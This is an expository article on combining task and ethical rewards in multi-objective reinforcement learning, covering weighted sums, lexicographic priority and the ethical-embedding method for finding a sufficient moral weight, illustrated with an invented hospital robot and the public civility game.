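# Reducing several rewards to one in reinforcement learning, and whether a moral priority survives

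## Several rewards, one learner, and what a moral priority asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number called the reward, which the designer has set high for wanted results and low for unwanted ones. The agent has to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as it can over time, without being given a list of correct moves.

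Designers often have more than one aim. A delivery robot should make its deliveries and avoid knocking people down. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed the use of reinforcement learning in machine ethics, the study of ethical behaviour in autonomous systems, and found that learning with several rewards was among the most common approaches. It is appealing because the designer can write the moral requirement as a separate reward from the task. But standard learning algorithms work on a single number, so some rule must first combine the rewards, and a moral aim that the designer put ahead of the task may no longer be ahead of it afterwards.

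### One reward

The standard model of a learning environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (for the robot, where it stands, what it carries and who is in the corridor), actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it can give either a single action or probabilities for several. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one of the robot's working shifts.

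Later rewards usually count for less than early ones. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps after the first reward counts as $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. The discounted sum of all rewards is the return. Since chance plays a part in the environment and sometimes in the policy, the same policy can bring different returns on different days, and its value is the return to expect on average:

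$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

A single reward makes the learning problem tractable, partly because it puts policies in a complete order. From a given starting state, one policy's value is higher than another's, lower, or the same. One policy might be better from some states and worse from others, but *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) cites a classical theorem that at least one policy is best from every state. Among the best policies, there is always one that picks a fixed action in each state, so a learner can limit its search to policies of that kind.

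Values also obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. The best value of a state equals the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

Here $T$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$. The recursion works because the return is a plain sum. The reward already collected is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent can ignore it when choosing what to do.

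Q-learning, one of the oldest and simplest algorithms, rests on this recursion. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, its current estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the entry a little towards what it has just seen:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

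The learning rate $\alpha$ controls the size of each update. In a finite environment with bounded, discounted rewards, the table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and $\alpha$ shrinks at a suitable pace. Picking the action with the highest entry in each state is then an optimal policy.

### Two rewards, and no best policy

A multi-objective MDP differs from an ordinary MDP only in that each step returns several rewards. Here there are two. The individual reward is for the agent's own task, without moral considerations, and the ethical reward measures how far the agent's conduct respects a moral norm or value. A policy therefore has a value vector, $\mathbf{V}^\pi = (V_0^\pi, V_e^\pi)$, which lists its expected total individual reward and then its expected total ethical reward. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement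 Learning Architecture* (2025) calls this model a popular choice for adding a moral dimension to a learning problem.

Suppose a hospital robot gets an individual reward of 1 for each delivery of medicines and an ethical reward of −1 each time it knocks into somebody. An episode is one shift, and rewards are not discounted. The policies and figures below are invented for illustration.

| Policy | Individual value $V_0$ (deliveries) | Ethical value $V_e$ |
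|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 0 |
| Brisk | 9 | −1 |
| Hurried | 11 | −3 |
| Reckless | 14 | −4 |

Careful is better than Parked on any sensible view, because it makes more deliveries and has no more collisions. Careful therefore Pareto-dominates Parked, meaning that it is at least as good on every reward and better on one. The other four policies form the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Careful does better than Reckless on one reward and worse on the other, so the table doesn't determine which is best, and further measurement won't either. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that value vectors give only a partial ordering of policies, and that completing the ordering requires information about how to prioritise the objectives.

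One response is to keep the rewards as a vector. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this deliberately, considering the whole Pareto front so that ethical trade-offs stay explicit. This approach has some merit, because combining rewards into one number loses information. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has smashed a vase. From a single combined value, an engineer learns only that swerving would have reduced the value by 3.451 units. Separate values would show that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%, a trade-off a person can dispute. But the robot can follow only one policy at a time, so someone still has to choose one.

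A scalarisation is a rule that turns several rewards or values into one number. Researchers have long disputed whether a suitable one always exists. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Roijers and colleagues read the hypothesis as compatible with people having several aims, but as implying that a designer can always choose a scalarisation and then build an ordinary MDP whose expected return equals the scalarised value for every policy. Either step can fail, because a designer may be unable to state the rule, and a rule that is easy to state may not fit into a sum of step-by-step rewards.

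### Weighted sums and the convex hull

The conversion is painless when the scalarisation is linear, that is, a weighted sum. With the individual reward's weight fixed at 1, the only free quantity is the ethical weight $w$, the factor that multiplies the ethical reward before the two are added:

$$V_0 + w V_e = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^k \left(r_{0,k+1} + w\, r_{e,k+1}\right)\right]$$

Practitioners like this method because, as the equation shows, weighting the totals is equivalent to weighting the rewards at each step. The designer can therefore run Q-learning on the weighted sum of the two rewards as they arrive. Many texts instead use weights that add up to 1. Dividing both weights by $1 + w$ gives this form without changing the ranking of the policies.

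Applied to the invented hospital robot, three ethical weights give these scores:

| Policy | $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Brisk | 8 | **7** | 4 |
| Hurried | 8 | 5 | −4 |
| Reckless | **10** | 6 | −6 |

Reckless is best for any weight below about 1.67, Brisk from there up to 3, and Careful above 3. No other single policy dominates Hurried, but it is never best because a mixture of Brisk and Reckless does better. Suppose the robot rolls a die before each shift and follows Brisk one time in three and Reckless otherwise. On average it makes 12.3 deliveries with 3 collisions, which is more deliveries than Hurried makes with the same number of collisions. The mixture's weighted score lies between those of Brisk and Reckless, so at every positive weight at least one of them scores as high as the mixture or higher, and therefore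 higher than Hurried.

The convex hull is the set of value vectors that are best for at least one weighted sum with positive weights. Here it contains Careful, Brisk and Reckless. This definition is slightly narrower than the one in geometry, where the hull of these five points would also include Parked, an extreme point that is not best for any positive weights. Searching by trying different weights finds only policies on the hull.

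The weights are hard to choose. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes an algorithm for strictly prioritised objectives, criticises weighted sums for requiring much domain knowledge and tuning. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow as one in which an engineer guesses the weights, observes the resulting behaviour and guesses again, and the behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. In the hospital table, for example, raising the weight from 2.9 to 3.1 removes the last collision, but raising it from 3.1 to 100 does not change the best policy.

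### Lexicographic order

A lexicographic order ranks policies by the first objective and uses the second only to break ties, as a dictionary does with the letters of words. With the ethical reward first, the hospital policies rank, from best to worst, Careful, Parked, Brisk, Hurried, Reckless. Careful and Parked tie on ethical value, and Careful ranks higher because it makes more deliveries. Brisk makes nine deliveries but ranks below Parked because it causes a collision and Parked does not.

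Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the best policy under such an order by repeated filtering. The procedure starts with all policies and keeps those with the highest expected total of the first reward. Among those, it keeps the ones with the highest expected total of the second, and so on down the list. With the ethical reward first and the individual reward second, this leaves an ethical-optimal policy, which does best on the individual reward among all policies that do best on the ethical reward. In the table, that policy is Careful. They motivate this approach with Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, in which some aims categorically outrank others. They see no straightforward way, in general, to write such a task as one reward without sometimes giving the agent an incentive to put a lesser aim first.

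### What the priority rules out

A strict moral priority means that no gain on the task, however large, can make up for a loss on the moral objective, however small. The lexicographic order expresses exactly this. Three weaker arrangements resemble it and lead to the same behaviour in many environments.

Even with a heavy ethical weight, enough extra deliveries can outweigh a collision. At $w = 5$, one collision offsets five deliveries, which looks like a priority only because none of the five policies offers more than three extra deliveries for the first collision. Suppose the hospital opens a shortcut that allows twelve deliveries with one collision. At the same weight, the new policy scores $12 - 5 = 7$ and beats Careful's 6. The designer can raise the weight again, and under suitable conditions a theorem guarantees that some finite weight is high enough, but that weight depends on the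 environment and the policies available in it.

With a minimum standard, the moral objective takes precedence until the standard is met and then stops counting. Suppose the standard is at most one collision per shift, and Brisk causes exactly one in every shift. Brisk meets the standard and wins because it makes more deliveries than Careful. Under a strict priority, Careful would win because it causes no collisions. When no policy meets the standard, a lexicographic order still selects the least harmful one, but a minimum standard alone gives no basis for choosing. Skalse and colleagues count this in favour of their lexicographic approach, since the designer need not know in advance what level of safety the environment allows.

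An average limit applies to the expected total, usually through a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises the individual value while keeping the expected number of violations at or below a limit $d$. Roijers and colleagues point out that this does contain a priority, because a policy that breaks the limit ranks below every policy that keeps it, however well it performs the task. But the priority is on keeping within the limit, not on having as few expected violations as possible. The two coincide only if the designer sets $d$ at the lowest level that any policy can reach.

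An average also doesn't show how harm is distributed across shifts. Suppose the hospital example included an Erratic policy that makes nine deliveries a shift, like Brisk, but causes no collisions in nine shifts out of ten and collides with ten people in the tenth. Its value vector is $(9, -1)$, the same as Brisk's, so no rule based only on value vectors can distinguish the two policies. A limit of one collision per shift on average allows both, while a limit of one collision in every shift excludes Erratic.

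### Three tests of survival

Writers who ask whether reducing several rewards to one number "preserves" a moral priority do not always mean the same thing by "preserves". The word could have at least three meanings, each with its own test.

An ethical weight passes the best-policy test if every policy that is optimal for the single number is also ethical-optimal. In the hospital example, a weight of 5 passes because Careful has the highest single number.

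The single number passes the ranking test if it puts all policies in the same order as the priority does. The weight of 5 fails because Brisk scores 4 and Parked scores 0, although Parked harms nobody. Any weight above 9 would order this short list correctly, but with a continuum of value vectors there may be no number that preserves the whole order. The lower ranks matter in practice because a learner that stops short of the optimum ends up with a lower-ranked policy. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give the example of a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. A designer who specifies only the best behaviour, reaching the goal quickly, has not said whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. They distinguish three kinds of task that a reward might have to express: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and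 an ordering of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that a run produces.

Two policies can also differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches, and then no reward can rank one above the other. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats such policies as interchangeable. The ranking test does the same, because it compares value vectors.

The episode test asks whether the priority holds within every single episode or only across the average of many. Much depends on where the averaging takes place. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of total rewards from one episode and $u$ a scalarisation, which this literature calls a utility function. A designer can apply $u$ after averaging or before:

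$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

The left-hand expression is the utility of the average, called scalarised expected returns (SER), and the right-hand one is the average of the utility, called expected scalarised returns (ESR). They are equal when the utility is a weighted sum, but with other utilities the best policy can depend on which one is used. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice between them with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed, early days make up for late ones, so SER is the right measure. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey must be judged separately, so ESR is the right measure.

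Moral harm often resembles the strict employer's case. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) argue that good conduct in one episode does not restore a creature harmed in another. In their experiments, four training methods had similar average violations but differed clearly when compared episode by episode. Using the average of the utility stops good episodes from offsetting bad ones, but, as they acknowledge, it does not guarantee that every episode is free of violations, because the environment and the policy still involve chance.

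All three tests concern the target of learning, so a reduction may pass them and the trained agent may still misbehave because the algorithm did not find the target's optimum. The convergence result for Q-learning assumes a table with an entry for every state and action. Large problems require a neural network instead, and Vishwanath and colleagues note that such learners often fail to converge to an optimum. Lexicographic targets can add to the difficulty. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that earlier algorithms for them sometimes could not reach the goal state. Convergence also does not prevent harm during training, since an agent that has to try every action in every state will try the harmful ones too. Skalse and colleagues claim safety only for the policy that their algorithms learn in the limit, not for the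 agent's behaviour during training.

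## A moral weight large enough to protect the best policy

For the hospital robot, any ethical weight above 3 makes Careful the best policy. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proved that a large enough weight exists in every finite environment where fully ethical behaviour is possible, and gave an algorithm for finding one. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) added a method for turning moral norms into an ethical reward.

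They call the technique ethical embedding. The designer multiplies the ethical reward by a weight and adds it to the individual reward. The weight is large enough that the agent collects the most reward by acting ethically. The agent then learns in an ordinary MDP, which they call an ethical environment, and can use any standard algorithm. The theorem covers only the best-policy test.

### From norms to rewards

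Moral philosophers traditionally sorted actions into the obligatory, the prohibited and the permitted. In the mid-twentieth century, J. O. Urmson and Roderick Chisholm pointed out that some acts, such as charity, fit this scheme badly because they are good but not required. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore define a moral value, such as civility, by a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or requires an action, and an evaluation function, which scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly in its favour).

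The ethical reward is the unweighted sum of a normative reward and an evaluative reward, because the researchers regard both dimensions as equally important. The normative reward is −1 for every norm the agent breaks at a given step, whether by doing something prohibited or by omitting something obligatory. The evaluative reward is positive for praiseworthy actions and 0 for all others. Even a blameworthy action earns 0 if the norms permit it, because the researchers did not want to restrict the agent further.

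The designer still has to supply the norms and the scores. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave the choice of moral theory open and address only how to build a chosen value into an agent. They also assume that the norms do not contradict one another, which excludes genuine moral dilemmas.

An ethical policy, in their definition, is one that does as well as any policy can on both parts:

$$V_{\text{norm}}^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{norm}}^{\pi'} \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{praise}}^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{praise}}^{\pi'}$$

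Taken literally, the condition on norms requires only that an ethical policy have the lowest possible expected penalty, so an ethical policy can sometimes break a norm if every policy does. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest individual value among the ethical policies.

An ethical policy must maximize both normative value and evaluative value, which is stricter than maximizing their sum, the ethical value. If at least one ethical policy exists, the two requirements select the same policies. An ethical policy's ethical value is the highest normative value plus the highest evaluative value, and another policy can match that sum only by reaching both maxima.

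### Computing the smallest weight

The task is to find an ethical weight $w$ such that every optimal policy for the reward $R_0 + w\,(R_{\text{norm}} + R_{\text{praise}})$ is ethical-optimal. For the hospital robot, $w$ must be greater than 3, because at $w = 3$ the Careful and Brisk policies both score 6 and a learner might settle on either. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight that works, to keep the new environment as close as possible to the original.

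Their algorithm begins by computing the convex hull with convex hull value iteration, a method that Leon Barrett and Srini Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and action and recomputes it from the Bellman equation until the numbers stop changing. Convex hull value iteration stores a set of value vectors instead. To update the set for an action, it combines the sets of the possible next states according to their probabilities, multiplies by the discount factor and adds the immediate reward vector. It then pools the vectors for all actions in the state and discards those not best for any weights. This is safe because the remaining vectors include the best way to continue for any weight the designer later picks.

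The next step is to take the two vectors on the hull with the highest ethical values. The vector with the highest belongs to the ethical-optimal policy. Write it as $(V_0^*, V_e^*)$ and the runner-up as $(V_0', V_e')$. The last step finds the weight at which the ethical-optimal policy overtakes the runner-up:

$$V_0^* + w V_e^* > V_0' + w V_e' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > \frac{V_0' - V_0^*}{V_e^* - V_e'}$$

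The numerator is the individual value the agent gives up by acting ethically, and the denominator is the ethical value it gains. For the hospital robot, the runner-up is Brisk and the threshold is $(9-6)/(0+1) = 3$.

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar proved that comparing the ethical-optimal policy with the runner-up is enough in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version of the work. The 2021 conference paper compares it with every other policy on the hull. The workshop proof is terse, but a graph shows why one comparison is enough. If we plot each policy's score against $w$, we get a straight line that starts at the policy's individual value and has its ethical value as its slope. The runner-up is on the hull, so at some weight no policy scores higher. Above that weight, it stays ahead of every policy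 with a lower ethical value, because its line is steeper than theirs. The ethical-optimal policy can only overtake the runner-up at that weight or a higher one, so once it does, it is ahead of all the other policies too.

The argument fails if the designer picks the runner-up from all policies rather than from the hull. Suppose the hospital robot also had a Dawdling policy, with 6.5 deliveries and half a collision per shift. Dawdling would have the second-highest ethical value, and Careful beats it at any weight above 1. But at a weight of 1.1, Careful scores 6, still below Brisk at 7.9 and Reckless at 9.6. Comparing Careful with Dawdling gives too low a weight because Dawdling is off the hull. A robot that tossed a coin each morning between Careful and Brisk would also average half a collision per shift, but it would make 7.5 deliveries.

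When coin-tossing policies are included, there is no second-highest ethical value, because the robot can bring its ethical value arbitrarily close to Careful's by choosing Brisk rarely enough. This doesn't affect the threshold. A mixture that picks Brisk with probability $p$ gains $3p$ deliveries and causes $p$ collisions, so the ratio of deliveries gained to collisions is 3 for every $p > 0$. The algorithm needs only the corners of the hull, which deterministic policies supply.

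### The public civility game

The researchers illustrate the calculation with the public civility game, a small grid in which two agents walk side by side to their destinations. A piece of garbage blocks the agent on the left, which is the one that learns. The learning agent can push the garbage aside, which may hit its neighbour, or push it into a wastebasket, which takes longer. The neighbour has a 50% chance of standing still on its first step and otherwise always walks forward.

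The individual reward is 20 for reaching the destination and −1 for every other step. In the 2022 version, the ethical reward is −1 for hitting the neighbour and 1 for putting the garbage in the basket. The discount factor is 0.7. Convex hull value iteration finds three policies on the hull. The researchers call them Unethical, Regimented and Ethical, though more descriptive names are uncivil, norm-only and civic.

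| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Norm-only | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Civic | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The norm-only policy is the runner-up, so the weight must exceed $(1.43 - 0.59)/(0.24 - 0.12) = 0.84/0.12 = 7$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add a small margin and set it to 7.1.

The table can be checked by hand because the rewards are simple. An agent that arrives with its fourth action has an individual value of $-(1 + 0.7 + 0.49) + 0.343 \times 20 = 4.67$, which matches the uncivil policy. Arriving with the sixth action gives 0.59, which matches the civic one. A reward of 1 that comes four steps after the first reward counts as $0.7^4 = 0.24$, so the civic agent puts the garbage in the basket with its fifth action. A five-step route that neither hits the neighbour nor uses the basket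 would have the values 2.27 and 0, and the norm-only figures lie exactly halfway between these and the civic policy's. Presumably the norm-only agent pushes the garbage aside when its neighbour's first move makes this safe, and uses the basket otherwise.

The 7 comes from the same arithmetic. On both the five-step route and the civic route, the agent earns −1 for each of its first four actions. With its fifth action it either reaches the destination and earns 20, or uses the basket, earns $w - 1$, and reaches the destination one step later for a discounted reward of $0.7 \times 20 = 14$. The civic route is better if $w - 1 + 14 > 20$, that is, if $w$ is greater than the 7 the agent loses by arriving one step late.

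That loss depends on where the agent starts, so one inequality may not be enough. Suppose episodes could also begin one step further from the basket (an invented variation). The civic route would then reach the destination two steps late, and the inequality would become $-1 + 0.7(w - 1) + 0.49 \times 20 > 20$, or $w > 17$. A designer who computed the weight from the original position alone would choose 7.1, and the agent would skip the basket whenever it began from the new position.

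For this reason Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require the ethical-optimal policy to be strictly ahead in every state. In practice they solve one inequality for each possible starting state. States the agent reaches later need no separate check, because if a less ethical continuation were at least as good there, a policy that included it would have been at least as good from the start. The check doesn't cover states the ethical-optimal policy never visits. If a fault or a person moved the robot into one of them, the weight might be too low.

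### A weight of 7, or of 0.7

Some figures in the 2022 paper don't match its table. The passage on training gives the weight as 0.71 instead of 7.1, and the civic policy's ethical value as 2.4 instead of 0.24. Both numbers are correct in the workshop paper, where hitting the neighbour earns −10 and using the basket earns 10. All ethical values there are ten times as large, and the threshold is a tenth as large, at 0.7. The mismatched figures are almost certainly left over from the workshop paper.

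Using the leftover weight of 0.71 in the 2022 game, with ethical rewards of 1 and −1, would produce the opposite of what the researchers intended. The uncivil policy would score about 4.3 and the civic policy about 0.8, so the agent would learn to push the garbage aside whether or not it hit its neighbour. With a weight of 7.1, the civic policy scores highest at 2.29, followed by norm-only at 2.28 and uncivil at 1.12.

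The weight and the size of the ethical reward affect what the agent learns only through their product. In their experiments, Singh and colleagues set the penalty for a violation at 10, which has the same effect as a penalty of 1 with a weight ten times as high. One therefore cannot interpret an ethical weight without knowing the scale of both rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite a similar criticism of weighted sums by Peter Vamplew and co-authors, that the relative scale of the individual rewards strongly influences what the agent learns. If the reward for reaching the destination in the civility game rose from 20 to 40, the threshold would rise from 7 to 13, and at the old weight of 7.1 the uncivil policy would be the best one again. The algorithm addresses this criticism by computing the weight for the given scale, but the designer has to run it again after every change to the rewards.

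The training run used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.8. The agent usually took the action with the highest value in its table and occasionally took a random one. After 5,000 iterations it had learned the civic policy. Its value vector settled at 0.59 and 2.4 in fewer than 1,500 episodes. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report the same numbers as the workshop paper, so the agent probably trained with the larger ethical rewards, for which 0.71 is the right weight.

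The run is modest evidence. The researchers expected the result, since the theorem already establishes which policy is optimal and Q-learning reliably finds the optimum in a world this small. A constant learning rate does not meet the usual conditions for convergence in a random environment, but the only random event here is the neighbour's first step. The workshop paper describes the game as far from realistic and lists more complex environments as future work.

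### Why a sufficient weight exists

The proof compares the ethical-optimal policy with each unethical policy in turn. Let $\rho$ be an unethical policy. At weight $w$, the ethical-optimal policy leads it by

$$(V_0^* - V_0^{\rho}) + w\,(V_e^* - V_e^{\rho})$$

The first bracket may be negative, because $\rho$ may do better on the agent's own task. The second bracket is positive in at least one state, since $\rho$ is unethical. As $w$ grows, the lead in that state eventually becomes positive and stays positive. Every unethical policy therefore has a crossing point, a weight above which it is no longer optimal. Once $w$ is above all the crossing points, only ethical policies can be optimal. These all have the same ethical value, so the optimal one is the one that earns the most individual reward, which makes it ethical-optimal. In the civility game, the civic policy overtakes the uncivil one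 at a weight of about 5.5 and the norm-only one at 7.

The argument depends on there being a largest crossing point, which is guaranteed when there are finitely many states and actions. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies (four actions in each of ten states give about a million), so one of their crossing points must be the largest. There are infinitely many policies that choose at random, but they don't affect the argument, because a random policy is optimal only if every action it might take is also optimal. If the list of policies to beat is infinite, the crossing points can rise without limit, and then no fixed weight is enough.

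Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove the same result slightly differently, by showing that the ethical-optimal value vector always lies on the convex hull. The usual objection to weighted sums, that they reach only policies on the hull, therefore doesn't apply here. A strict priority selects an extreme, and in a finite environment the extremes are always on the hull.

The second premise is that at least one ethical policy exists. The researchers link it to the principle that "ought implies can", which means nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They concede that their definition of ethical behaviour may look too restrictive, but ask readers to accept it because it makes a guarantee possible, much as game theorists assume perfectly rational players.

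If the norms can be kept completely, this premise has another benefit. Penalties are never positive, so good episodes cannot offset bad ones in the normative value. An expected total of exactly 0 therefore means that the agent has zero probability of breaking a norm in any episode. The civic policy has an expected total of 0, so it passes both the episode test and the best-policy test, even though the designer compared only averages.

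The last premise is that the learner finds an optimal policy, so *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* limits the guarantee to agents whose policy is close enough to optimal. In the civility game, it must be very close. At the recommended weight of 7.1, the civic policy scores only 0.012, or about 0.5 per cent, higher than the norm-only policy. An agent could come within one per cent of the optimum and still ignore the basket whenever it could do so without hitting anybody.

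A weight of 14 would widen the lead to 0.84, about a fifth of the civic policy's score. A smaller weight disturbs the original environment less but leaves a smaller safety margin, so the smallest sufficient weight is a poor choice if the learner is imperfect. Very high weights make the differences in individual reward small compared with the ethical reward, and the agent may then be slow to learn its own task.

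An agent that falls further short of the best policy may do something worse than ignore the basket. At a weight of 7.1, standing still forever scores about −3.3 and the uncivil policy scores 1.12, so a learner choosing between only these two would pick the uncivil policy, which sometimes hits the neighbour. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues stress that the agent remains free to break the norms during training and learns from penalties not to.

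### When praise can buy a violation

If no ethical policy exists, the theorem does not apply, but the designer can still add up the rewards and train an agent. The policy the agent learns then depends on how the penalties compare with the praise within the ethical reward.

Suppose the hospital robot gets a penalty of 1 for each collision and praise of 1 for each patient it helps after a fall. It has two policies. Steady causes no collisions and helps one patient per shift. Rushing causes one collision and helps three patients. Neither policy is ethical, because Steady earns less praise than Rushing, and Rushing does worse on norms.

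| Policy | Normative value | Evaluative value | Ethical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rushing | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Rushing has the higher ethical value because its two extra acts of help outweigh the collision. Raising the ethical weight therefore only strengthens the preference for Rushing. Ethics still takes priority over the task, but the agent can violate an ethical prohibition if it does enough good to offset the violation.

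Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues intended to prevent this by keeping penalties and praise as separate rewards, so that an agent will not pile up praiseworthy acts while disregarding norms. But the separation exists only in the definition of an ethical policy. The learner receives a single number in which both count equally, and which does not mark the collision as prohibited. The protection comes from the assumption that an ethical policy exists, because the learner then never has to choose between keeping the norms and earning praise.

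The premise fails more easily than it may appear to. It requires an ethical policy to do its good deeds as early as any policy could, because praise counts for less the later it comes. In a civility game where the fastest way to the basket hits the neighbour and the safe way takes one step longer, the safe route would earn praise worth $0.7^5 = 0.17$ instead of 0.24, so no policy would both earn the most praise and avoid hitting the neighbour. The failure is harmless here because the penalty for hitting the neighbour is far larger than the 0.07 that the agent would gain. The sum gives the wrong result only if the extra praise is worth more than the penalty.

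A heavier weight on norms than on praise would help. In the hospital example, Steady wins if the weight on norms is more than twice the weight on praise and the ethical reward as a whole is heavy enough. The conference paper's general formula has a separate weight for each, but the theorem sets them equal, which does no harm as long as an ethical policy exists. With unequal weights, the designer faces the original problem again within the ethical reward, with norms in place of ethics and praise in place of the task.

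*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance (2022)* avoids the conflict by using a single ethical reward, for compliance with norms, and restates the theorem for that case. The agent keeps one table of estimates for its task and another for compliance, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. A finite, discounted MDP always has a policy that maximises this one ethical reward, so there are no separate maxima to reconcile. Several norms can still share the reward, in which case avoiding several minor violations can offset a serious one.

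### Solving the problem in order to simplify it

To find the weight, the algorithm must first compute the convex hull, which already contains the ethical-optimal policy, so the designer could give the agent that policy directly. Finding the hull also takes more computation than solving an ordinary MDP. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues estimate that it takes about $n \log n$ times as much as ordinary value iteration, where $n$ is the number of policies on the hull. They reduce this by computing only the part of the hull that belongs to weights of the form they need. Value iteration also requires the probability of every transition, which Q-learning does not.

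Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues still reduce the problem to a single reward because this makes learning easier for the agent. They think of the designer as shaping an environment in which even a basic learner has an incentive to act ethically.

This is a good reason if the designer and the learner are different parties. For example, a platform might set the rewards for agents that other companies build, but be unable to install a policy in them or choose how they learn. It is a weaker reason if one team controls both, because that team would be training an agent to rediscover a policy it already has. The team might still want to do this if it can compute the hull only for a simplified model and the agent has to learn in the full environment. But then the weight also comes from the simplified model and may be too low for the full environment.

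A designer can sometimes avoid computing the hull by using a cruder bound. No crossing point can be higher than the largest possible difference in individual value divided by the smallest possible nonzero difference in ethical value. The hospital robot's individual values span 14 deliveries, and its smallest nonzero difference in ethical value is at least one collision. Any weight above 14 is therefore sufficient, although a weight of 3 would also be enough.

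The bound is useful only if the smallest ethical difference is known and not too small. If two deterministic policies could differ by one collision in a million shifts, the same calculation would give a weight of 14 million.

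## Where no fixed weight is enough

A finite environment has a sufficient weight because the ratio of task reward gained to ethical value lost has a maximum across the policies that fall short ethically. A fixed weight can fail if this ratio has no upper limit, or if the environment changes after the designer has computed the weight. The hospital calculations below again use invented numbers.

### Violations of any size

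So far the hospital robot has either hit somebody or not. Suppose it instead chooses how far to cut into the clear space around people in the corridor. An intrusion of size $a$, between 0 and 1, has a moral cost of $a$ and saves time worth $\sqrt{a}$, so the first few centimetres save the most. The weighted score is

$$\sqrt{a} - w a$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best intrusion, $a = 1/(4w^2)$. At a weight of 5 the robot intrudes by 0.01, and at a weight of 50 by 0.0001. No finite weight brings the intrusion to zero, because the gain per unit of intrusion is $1/\sqrt{a}$, which grows without limit as $a$ shrinks.

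If the time saved were worth $3a$, the ratio would be 3 for every intrusion, and any weight above 3 would remove intrusions completely. The two cases differ in how much the first small amount of violation is worth per unit. If that rate is finite and further violation is never worth more per unit, any weight above the rate is enough.

In the square-root case, no weight passes the best-policy test, but the designer can still make the harm as small as desired. That may be good enough for a norm about personal space, but not for one that forbids even the smallest violation, such as a ban on opening confidential records, if the agent can open them a little at a time.

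A designer can also create this problem through the shape of the penalty. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) analysed it for model predictive control, in which a controller uses a model to plan a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. They applied this to automated driving, ranking safety rules first, then legal rules, then comfort, and compared penalties proportional to the size of a violation with penalties proportional to its square. A proportional penalty can enforce a rule exactly at a finite weight. A squared penalty cannot do so if breaking the rule would improve the other objectives, because the penalty for a small violation rises too slowly to offset that improvement. The remaining violation shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/w$.

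In one of their examples, a vehicle has four moves to get as close as possible to position 10. A safety rule forbids it to pass position 3, and a comfort rule penalizes moves shorter than 1.5. With squared penalties and a weight of 1 on comfort, they calculate that a safety weight of 77.5 cuts the overshoot to 0.1. By the same arithmetic, a weight of 775 cuts it to about 0.01. If the safety penalty were instead proportional to the overshoot, a weight of 15.5 would stop the vehicle exactly at 3, because moving further from there gains 14 per unit of distance on the task and 1.5 on comfort.

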